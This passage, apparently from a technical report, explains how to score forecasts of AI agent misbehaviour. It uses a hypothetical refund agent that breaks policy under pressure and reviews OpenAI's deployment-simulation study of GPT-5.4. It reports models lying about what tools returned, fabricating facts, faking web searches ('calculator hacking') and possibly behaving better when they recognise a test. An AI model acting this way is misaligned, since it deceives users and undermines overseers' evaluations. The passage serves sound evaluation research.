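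| No supervisor | 5% | 24 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| Urgency | 8% | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Both pressures | 20% | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

Three of the forecast rates lie inside their intervals. The forecaster badly underestimated the violation rate when the customer is calm and no supervisor is available. If the true rate in that condition were 5%, fewer than one test in 1,000 would produce 24 or more violations.

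To judge the forecast as a whole, the team needs something to compare it with. If the shop's previous agent broke the policy in 8% of its test episodes, for example, someone who knew only that could have forecast 8% for every condition.

### Scores for rates

The share of correct directions is the easiest score to understand. In the refund test, one pressure can be added at a time in four ways, by adding urgency with or without a supervisor present, or by removing the supervisor with or without urgency. The forecaster predicted that each change would raise the violation rate, and each did. Comparing every pair of conditions is stricter because it includes pairs that differ in both pressures. The forecaster ordered five of the six pairs correctly. The error was predicting more violations under urgency alone than with only the supervisor missing, when the agent in fact broke the policy more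 often with the supervisor missing. Assigning the four predicted rates to the conditions at random would get at least five pairs right one time in six, so this result is weak evidence of skill.

Correlation also takes the size of the differences into account. If f is the forecast rate in a condition, o is the observed rate, and f̄ and ō are the averages over all conditions, the correlation is

r = Σ(f − f̄)(o − ō) / √(Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²)

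For the refund forecast, the correlation r is 0.75. This is also weak evidence, because with only four conditions, 3 of the 24 possible ways to assign the four rates to them would give a correlation at least as high. A forecast can have a high r, or rank the conditions correctly, even when its predicted rates are wrong.

The formula is undefined for a constant forecast such as the flat 8%, which Blandfort and Pawar's rule would count as zero. It is also undefined when the agent's behaviour is constant. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model did not show the behaviour in any test condition. A forecaster who had correctly predicted zero throughout those nine would have received no credit.

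Two further scores measure how far the forecast rates are from the observed ones. Mean absolute error is the average of |f − o|. In the refund test, the errors are 0.5, 7, 3 and 5 percentage points, which average 3.9. The flat forecast's average is 5.1. Signed bias is the average of f − o, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The refund forecast's bias is +0.4 points, even though one of its rates is 7 points too low.

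An error of 3 percentage points matters more when the true rate is 1% than when it is 40%. Williams and colleagues therefore mostly report a multiplicative error, which is the forecast divided by the observed rate or the inverse, whichever is larger. A forecast of either double or half the observed rate has an error of 2. In their GPT-5.4 test, the forecast was too low by about 18 cases per 100,000 turns for sexual content and by only about 3 for extremism, but the multiplicative error was 1.2 for sexual content, compared with 3.5 for extremism.

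This ratio is infinite when a test finds no violations, so the researchers first replace each rate based on a count with (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), where K is the number of violations and N the number of episodes. This method, called Jeffreys smoothing, adds half a violation and half a compliant episode. The refund team's observed rates become 1.7%, 12.2%, 5.2% and 15.2%, and the forecast is wrong by factors of 1.1, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.3. Smoothing makes the ratio finite, but the ratio still doesn't mean much when counts are tiny. If the agent had never broken the policy in 200 episodes, the smoothed rate would be 0.25% and a 2% forecast would be 8 times too high. After 2,000 episodes without a violation, the same forecast would be 80 times too high.

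### Scores for probabilities

A forecast rate can also serve as the probability that a given episode will contain a violation. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The refund forecast scores 0.0759, slightly better than the flat forecast's 0.0768.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that such rules come from meteorology. Economists also use them to elicit people's beliefs.

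The absolute difference |p − y| looks similar but lacks this property, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives it as an example of an improper score. If the chance of a violation is below 50%, for example 15%, a forecast of 0% gives the smallest expected difference. Averaged over all 800 refund episodes, the difference is 0.151 for the forecast and 0.084 for a prediction that the agent will never break the policy. The team should therefore calculate absolute errors from the measured rates, not from single episodes.

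The log score is also strictly proper. It is −log p when a violation occurs and −log(1 − p) when it does not. For a condition with K violations in N episodes, the average is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Williams and colleagues used this binomial form in their preregistered tests because it corresponds to the probability of the observed count under the forecast. The refund forecast averages 0.280 and the flat forecast 0.288, using natural logarithms.

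The Brier and log scores differ most when events are rare. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that the Brier score depends on the absolute distance from the true probability, so if the true rate is below 50%, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, for example, a forecast of zero would beat a forecast of 5%. Under the log score, a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened even once. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the better choice when overconfidence could endanger lives.

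*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log score was infinite, which happens only when a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable for one such mistake to outweigh everything else. The penalty is easier to justify for forecasts of harmful behaviour, because a developer who says that something cannot happen may take no precautions against it. A forecaster who has seen no violations in a pilot can avoid the infinite penalty by smoothing the estimated rate so that it is above zero.

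AUC can also be applied to violations, as the chance that a random violation had a higher forecast than a random non-violation. The refund forecast scores 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the flat forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues stress that measures of this kind ignore calibration. Doubling all four refund rates would leave the AUC at 0.64.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, the team groups episodes by forecast and compares each forecast with the share of its episodes that contained a violation. Violations occurred in 15% of the episodes forecast at 20% and in 12% of those forecast at 5%. The flat forecast looks almost perfectly calibrated because it is close to the overall violation rate of 8.4%, but it would not help a shop decide when a supervisor has to be on duty, since it is the same for every episode.

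### Why the scores seem to disagree

The refund forecast's mean absolute error is about a quarter lower than the flat forecast's, but its Brier score is only about 1% lower. The Brier score differs less because it includes the randomness of single episodes. Within a condition, the average score equals o(1 − o) + (f − o)², where o is the observed rate and f is the forecast rate. The first term depends only on what the agent did, so no forecast of the rate can reduce it.

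| Condition | Chance: o(1 − o) | Error of the refund forecast: (f − o)² | Error of the flat 8% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 0.0148 | 0.0000 | 0.0042 |
| No supervisor | 0.1056 | 0.0049 | 0.0016 |
| Urgency | 0.0475 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Both pressures | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 |
| Average | 0.0738 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 |

Chance accounts for 97% of the refund forecast's score. Its avoidable error, the part a forecaster can influence, is 28% smaller than the flat forecast's. The log score divides in the same way, and its avoidable error is 37% smaller. In the table, the flat forecast was better for calm customers without a supervisor, and the two forecasts were equally wrong about urgency.

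Dimitriadis and colleagues instead divide the average score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. They first correct the forecasts by replacing each one with the observed rate, averaging the rates of neighbouring forecasts when those rates are in the wrong order. The refund forecasts of 5% and 8% would both become 8.5%, the average observed rate in those two conditions. Miscalibration is the amount by which this correction improves the Brier score, here 0.0015. Uncertainty is the score of the best possible constant forecast, 0.0767, and discrimination is the amount by which the corrected forecast beats it, 0.0023. The average score is therefore 0.0767 + 0.0015 − 0.0023 = 0.0759. The forecaster distinguished the conditions to some extent but lost much of the benefit by getting their rates wrong.

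A better score in one test may be luck. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasts' scores and preferring neither if the interval includes zero. The refund forecast's Brier score is better by 0.0008, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0039 better to 0.0023 worse. The interval for the log score also includes zero. If the observed rates stayed the same, the team would need about 2,800 episodes per condition for the Brier interval to exclude zero.

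Forecasts are even harder to tell apart when the event is rare. Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts of 0.1% and a third of that over 10,000 cases, which give expected counts of 10 and about 3. The result would favour the higher forecast only if there were more than 12 events, and the lower one only if there were fewer than two, so the most likely count under either forecast would not distinguish between them.

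### Baselines and noise ceilings

A flat rate is an easy baseline to beat, and the forecaster could lose to a harder one. Suppose the previous agent had been tested in the same four conditions and had violation rates of 2%, 10%, 5% and 14%. Predicting the same rates for the new agent would have given a mean absolute error of 0.9 points, far better than the forecaster's 3.9. Williams and colleagues used such a previous-rate baseline, and the average behaviour of other models is another option. Chan suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The best baseline depends on what the forecast is supposed to add. A shop that already has the previous agent's records gains little from a forecaster who can't improve on them.

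Weather forecasters use a skill score to compare a forecast with the baseline. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines it as 1 − BS/(p(1 − p)), where BS is the Brier score, p is the overall frequency of the event, and p(1 − p) is the Brier score from always forecasting p. The refund forecast has a skill of 1.1%, but even a forecast that matched all four observed rates exactly would have reached only 3.8%.

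That upper limit is a noise ceiling, the highest score that random error in the results allows. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it for correlations by simulation. They treat each measured rate as the true one, draw two random sets of results from those rates, and correlate the two sets. The average correlation over 300 such pairs is the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. They take the square root because both simulated sets contain random error, whereas a perfect forecast would contain none. They discard the comparison if the reliability is below 0.5 (a ceiling below about 0.71).

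In the refund test, the ceiling on the correlation is roughly 0.95, so the forecast's correlation of 0.75 is about four-fifths of the maximum. With 20 episodes per condition, the ceiling would have been only about 0.7. Other scores have similar limits. A forecast that gave the four true rates would still have a mean absolute error of about 1.4 points with 200 episodes per condition, and ranking the conditions correctly would give an AUC of only 0.69.

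Williams and colleagues use a sign-flip test to check whether forecasts beat a baseline across many conditions. They calculate the difference in log score for each category of misbehaviour, then average these differences under every possible combination of signs. If the forecasts are no better than the baseline, many combinations should give an average at least as favourable as the real one. For the refund forecast's Brier scores, 6 of the 16 combinations (38%) do. Four conditions are too few for this test, because a forecast no better than the baseline would still have a 1 in 16 chance of beating it in all four, which is above the usual 5% limit.

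Counting the categories in which a forecast beats the baseline can also lead to a different conclusion from averaging the scores. In the GPT-5.4 test, Williams and colleagues' forecasts beat the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average log score. Without one common behaviour, fabricated facts, the forecasts would have had the better average.

### The verdict on the refund prediction

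The original claim that the agent would seldom break the policy held in the condition with neither pressure, where the forecaster had predicted 2% and the agent broke it in 1.5% of episodes. Across all conditions, the agent broke the policy in 8.4% of episodes, and readers may disagree about whether that counts as "seldom".

Urgency probably makes violations more common, but the evidence is not yet conclusive. With a supervisor available, urgency raised the rate from 1.5% to 5%, close to the fourfold increase that the forecaster expected. But the lower rate is based on only three violations, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 7 points. Without a supervisor, the rate rose from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between rates o₁ and o₂, with n episodes per condition, is √(o₁(1 − o₁)/n + o₂(1 − o₂)/n). This is 3.4 points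 here, so the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from −3.7 to +9.7 points. By Miller's formula, the team would need about 2,030 episodes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The observed rate was highest with both pressures, as predicted. It was 10 points higher than with urgency alone (interval 4 to 16), so the supervisor's absence makes a difference when customers are urgent. The counts do not establish that both pressures together are worse than the supervisor's absence alone.

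The forecast's clearest failure concerns the condition that the verbal prediction left out. The agent broke the policy 7 points more often with a calm customer and no supervisor than with an urgent customer and a supervisor (interval 1.6 to 12.4 points). The forecaster had predicted the opposite order. Someone who had made only the verbal prediction could have claimed that it came true without discovering this mistake.

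Adding the observed effects of urgency and the missing supervisor to the 1.5% rate gives 15.5%, very close to the observed 15%, whereas multiplying them gives 40%. This is some support for the colleague who expected the two effects to add up, but it does not settle the argument either, because both effects are measured against the same three violations.

If the team had run 20 tasks ten times each, most of these intervals would be wider, and the evidence for urgency could disappear.

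### Faults in the usual scores

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways common scores can mislead. The paper covers models that forecast world events, but the same faults affect forecasts about agents.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that come true, gives forecasters no reason to state honest probabilities. All four refund rates are below 50%, so each converts to a prediction of "no violation", which was correct in 92% of episodes. The flat forecast and a forecast of "never" have the same accuracy.

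Calibration can make a useful forecast look worse than a useless one. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. A second forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster knows more but appears badly calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance were elected. The second forecaster does get the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

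The Brier score can also mislead when a test mixes common and rare events. In another of their examples, half the questions have a 50% chance of a yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the common ones averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the common ones averages about 0.10, which is a better score. A developer worried about rare, severe behaviour should therefore score it separately from common, minor misconduct.

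Wrong labels can also make honest forecasts score worse. Paleka and colleagues consider true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each label having a chance η of being wrong. They prove that a forecaster can improve the expected log score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that amount. If 5% of labels are wrong, the limits are 9% and 91%. Similarly, with the imperfect grader described earlier, a true refund rate of 2% would appear as 6.5%, so a forecaster who knew about the grader's errors would score better by writing 6.5%. The team can remove this incentive to misreport by correcting the rates before scoring, or by stating in advance that the forecast is about the grader's labels.

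Contests can also reward gambling over honest forecasting. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and forecasters must predict many flips of the second coin. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and has an expected log score of 0.69 per flip, where lower is better. Someone who always says two-thirds has an expected score of 0.64 if the guess about the hidden flip is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. If one contestant bets on each side and there are enough flips, the honest forecaster will almost certainly lose to one of them. Results across the conditions of an agent test can be linked in the same way, for example if they all depend on whether a new model treats written policies as binding. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and a regulator could similarly test them on several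 unrelated agents.

Some contests have used scores that reward dishonest forecasts. Earthquake researchers ranked forecasts with a gambling score, in which each forecaster's reward depends on what the others predict. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If the others' average forecast is too high, a forecast below the true probability can have a higher expected score than the true probability itself.

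No single score avoids all these faults. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If the team tests an agent in separate conditions, it should also publish the forecast and the count for each condition, so that readers can calculate any other score themselves.

### Unequal penalties for underestimating harm

Mean absolute error counts a forecast that is 5 points too low the same as one that is 5 points too high, though the consequences may be quite different. If the shop allows agents to work unsupervised only when the violation rate is below 10%, the forecast of 5% for calm customers would have led it to approve an agent whose observed rate was 12%. An equally large overestimate might only have delayed a safe release. Chan makes this argument about a model's capabilities and safety, where underestimating the danger could harm many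 people outside the company.

He also points out that heavier penalties for underestimates give developers a reason to overestimate. Suppose a developer thinks the violation rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%, and the regulator penalizes each point of underestimation three times as much as each point of overestimation. An honest central estimate would be 10%, but a forecast of 15% would minimize the expected penalty. With a ratio of nine to one, the best forecast would be 18%. If every developer raises its forecasts this way, the regulator will find it harder to tell a dangerous agent from one that its developer does not understand.

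Chan suggests two remedies. A regulator could judge the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, and give less weight to a high estimate with vague support. This relies on the regulator's judgement, and a clever developer may be able to argue convincingly for an inflated rate. The regulator could also penalise developers who consistently overestimate across many prediction evaluations. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, an honest developer would overestimate in 15 or more of 20 independent forecasts only about 2% of the time. However, forecasts about the same agent tend to err in the same direction, so each of the 20 should be about a different agent.

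A score can take unequal costs into account without penalising honest forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a family of proper scores that apply the costs to decisions based on the forecast. Suppose the shop can send episodes to a human reviewer, and missing a violation costs nine times as much as reviewing a compliant episode. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 10%. Using the refund forecast, the shop would have reviewed only the episodes with both pressures, resulting in 170 needless reviews and 37 missed violations, for a total cost of 170 + 9 × 37 = 503. Using the flat forecast, it would have reviewed none, at a cost of 603. Based on the observed rates, it should have reviewed every episode without a supervisor, which would have cost 463.

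Under this score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 8% gains nothing by writing 15%, because that would trigger a review they don't expect to be worthwhile. The score's weakness is that it depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast falls, so 0% and 9% receive the same score. A regulator could use it together with the log score and separately ask for a cautious upper estimate, such as a rate that the developer thinks has only a 10% chance of being exceeded. The developer could then express caution in the upper estimate without distorting the central one.

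## Checking whether forecasts from simulation hold in real use

The refund team has so far used a simulation to check forecasts made by other means. But the shop wants to know what the agent will do with real customers, and the violation rate in the simulation is itself a forecast of that. To test this forecast, the shop would have to release the agent and measure the same behaviour in real use. OpenAI has made this comparison for ChatGPT with about 1.3 million conversations, and Nubank has made a smaller one for a customer-service agent.

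### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which starts from real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams and colleagues describe its five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
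2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. If 25 of 100,000 replies contain hate speech, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

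The refund shop could replay last month's conversations in this way. The sample would contain real pleas in their real proportions, so nobody would have to decide how urgent customers talk or how many there are. But the method generates only one reply per conversation. A customer pleading for the third time is responding to the old agent, and might have given up sooner with a firmer agent.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but that may not hold for an agent under sustained pressure. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection reports that its model Beam never took the harmful action when continuing a fixed record that had reached a dangerous decision, but had a harmful compliance rate of 14.5% when another model played a malicious user who adapted over as many as 15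 turns. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring rules, so the difference between their results is not an exact measure of what testing a single reply misses.

### The GPT-5.4 test

For their main test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in old conversations with GPT-5.2. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured them in about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Eleven of the 20 are kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. The results cover only part of the model's real use, because the sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use through the coding tool Codex or other companies' software.

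The table gives six of the 20 rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

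The method did best on the first row, where lies about tools became three times as common and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became more common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, across this test and the retrospective ones.

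To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared the replayed rates of the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. They compared these predictions with those from Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave and that is part of OpenAI's usual safety tests. Of the 13 rates of disallowed content that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

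Those figures pool three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the score was four out of four against two out of four. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. Those tests had produced no unsafe replies on extremism from any model, so they could not predict a change in either direction.

The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. The forecasts had a slightly worse average log score than GPT-5.2's old rates. On the registered test, p was 0.66, which means that forecasts no better than the old rates would do at least this well about two times in three. Deployment simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of 11 comparisons where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of 9 where they changed less. This is partly to be expected, because a forecast of no change can't be far wrong when little changes. A developer also can't know in advance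 which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more.

### Three versions of the forecast

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. It had also made an error in converting the results of Challenging Prompts into rates, and correcting it improved that rival method's forecasts.

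| Version | Better than the old rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After release, before the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues base their conclusions on the last row and say that row's result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. Only the first row matches the situation of a developer deciding whether to release a model, and its forecasts did not clearly beat either rival. The April forecasts were outcome-blinded, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for about six weeks by then, and staff at the company that runs it could have formed an impression of its behaviour in other ways.

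OpenAI also tested its own method. It chose the categories and wrote the graders' instructions, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they can't obtain the conversations. The registration is public, and OpenAI's account is more credible because it published mistakes that had made the method look better. The same graders produced both the forecast and the observation, which can hide their errors. If a grader misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the two rates can match perfectly while the true rate is twice as high.

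### Separating the two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the ones people will have with the new model, or because the artificial environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. This replay used the same model and kind of conversation as real use, so any difference between its rates and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the environment (or from chance). The two replays shared a model and an environment, so any difference between them must come from the conversations.

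Suppose the forecast is 12 per 100,000, the second replay gives 8, and the real rate is 16. The old conversations made the estimate too high by a factor of 1.5, and the environment halved it. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.3.

In the GPT-5.4 test, most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this but report no later forecast that tests the fix against real use. A developer could look for such faults before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations and checking that the replays reproduce the known rates.

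The real rates also changed while a single model was in use. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's use than from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the most variable categories. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only source of the variation. The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations. Similarly, the refund shop might get a poor forecast for March if it replayed post-Christmas returns.

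### Whether models recognise the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, any forecast from that test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Williams and colleagues used three methods to look for signs that GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used language models to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader would want. The conventional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat.

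| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls the record a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The monitors also judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays.

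This is good evidence that replayed conversations lack the clues that let models recognize conventional tests, but weaker evidence that a model cannot tell replayed conversations from real ones. The copy judged one record at a time and never had to pick the real one from a pair, and a search of written reasoning misses anything the model does not write down. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue replies written by an older one and might notice the change of style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring here, because the replay predicted that the model would mention being evaluated in 2.7 of 100,000 replies and the real figure was 2.2.

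### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chat because its tools depend on things outside the conversation. If the refund agent looks up an order from last month, the order may have been refunded since, and the live system will return an answer the agent could not have received at the time. If the agent then issues a refund through the live system, the test causes the harm it was supposed to predict. The problem is worse for coding agents, since a single run may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and it is often impossible to rebuild the exact state of everything they touch.

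Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, for which they had a complete copy of the code, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. To make the imitation convincing, they gave GPT-5.4 the record of the original run, the code as it was at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 could execute many commands on the code in an isolated container and return the true result instead of inventing one.

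Another copy of GPT-5.4 was then given the real and simulated endings of each run, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

The simulated runs look real to GPT-5.4 after eight rounds of improving the simulator's and the judge's prompts in turn. But a tool response can look real and be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that imitate environments, sets a stricter standard by requiring the simulator to correctly predict how an action changes the environment and what the agent will see afterwards. A simulated refund tool that approves a request the real one would reject could look real to GPT-5.4 but fail this standard. The record of the original run also helps less when the new model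 takes a different path, which is when a forecast is most needed.

In a second, more direct check of prediction, GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs with simulated tools. Its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. This is evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. For GPT-5.5, the replay predicted more misbehaviour in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.5's actual rates in use.

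Even matching failure rates would not show that the simulation predicts individual cases correctly, since an agent could fail five tasks in simulation and five different ones in real use. *SimVerity* (2026) focuses on whether an agent that passes a particular task in simulation then fails it in physical deployment.

### Nubank's customer-service agent

The closest published case to the refund agent is Nubank's agent for handling card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* compares simulated and real conversations for four versions of that agent, all of which Nubank had already released. The researchers used 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version. GPT-4.1 mini graded both sets on five criteria, including whether the agent failed to reissue a card properly.

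Simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulation put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order. With only four versions, this is weak evidence. A simpler simulator, which used a strong language model without the main simulator's detailed planning, did worse and ranked the best version last. The main simulator predicted the order of the versions more reliably than their actual scores. For the worst version, the failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real use.

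The simulated customers also wrote far too much. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% for simulated ones, and specialists who read 100 conversations correctly identified 77 as real or simulated. The simulation was still useful for ranking versions, even though it wasn't convincing. OpenAI's simulated tools are convincing, but forecasts made with them have not yet been checked against real outcomes.

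Rankings are probably more reliable than rates, because the earlier tests showed that the choice of simulated customer can shift every score. A developer who compares two agents using the same simulated customer avoids some of this error, as long as the customer's behaviour doesn't favour one of them.

Nubank later used simulation to choose a new language model for a successor to this agent, then tested it on real customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points (95% interval: 7.95 to 9.69), and satisfaction did not clearly change. This shows that a model chosen using simulation can succeed in real use, but it is weak evidence that simulation predicts live results, because the simulation measured different things from the live test and did not forecast the 8.8-point rise. In simulation, the new model had also failed one criterion far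 more often than the old one (35.2% against 2.4%), and the developers reduced its failure rate by revising its instructions. The paper reports no live test of a candidate that was rejected in simulation, so we can't tell how many good candidates were rejected. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

### Public conversations and outside users

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the method used recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus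 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the test to five OpenAI models and find a correlation of 0.65 between the rates of misaligned behaviour in replayed WildChat conversations and the rates in real use. The replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no user in 2023 could have encountered it. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

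The method was much less accurate for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Its errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme values can distort an average like this, but a score that allows for random error in rare events was also significantly worse for these categories. WildChat is mostly short chats without tools, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, so it is likely to be of little help in forecasting how an agent will behave.

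Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Both methods may only be measuring ordinary faults, such as invented facts. The exercise also doesn't check a forecast, because nobody compared the results with real use of the other companies' models. The grader might also favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI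 model.

Reflection has adopted part of the approach in *Beam Model Technical Report*, which uses WildChat prompts in place of real traffic to check whether Beam is more likely to mention being tested during safety tests than in ordinary use. The report also estimates from 100,000 prompts that Beam will refuse about 2.3% of ordinary requests. Reflection does not compare either result with real use after release, so its work does not independently test whether such forecasts come true.

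### Rare events and new abilities

Like any finite test, replay can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The refund shop has far fewer conversations to replay, so its test can miss failures that are much more common than that.

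Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then adjusting the estimated rate to account for that selection. Jones and colleagues' extreme value method could also extend the estimate beyond the sample. Both methods still depend on old conversations that contain something close to the dangerous request.

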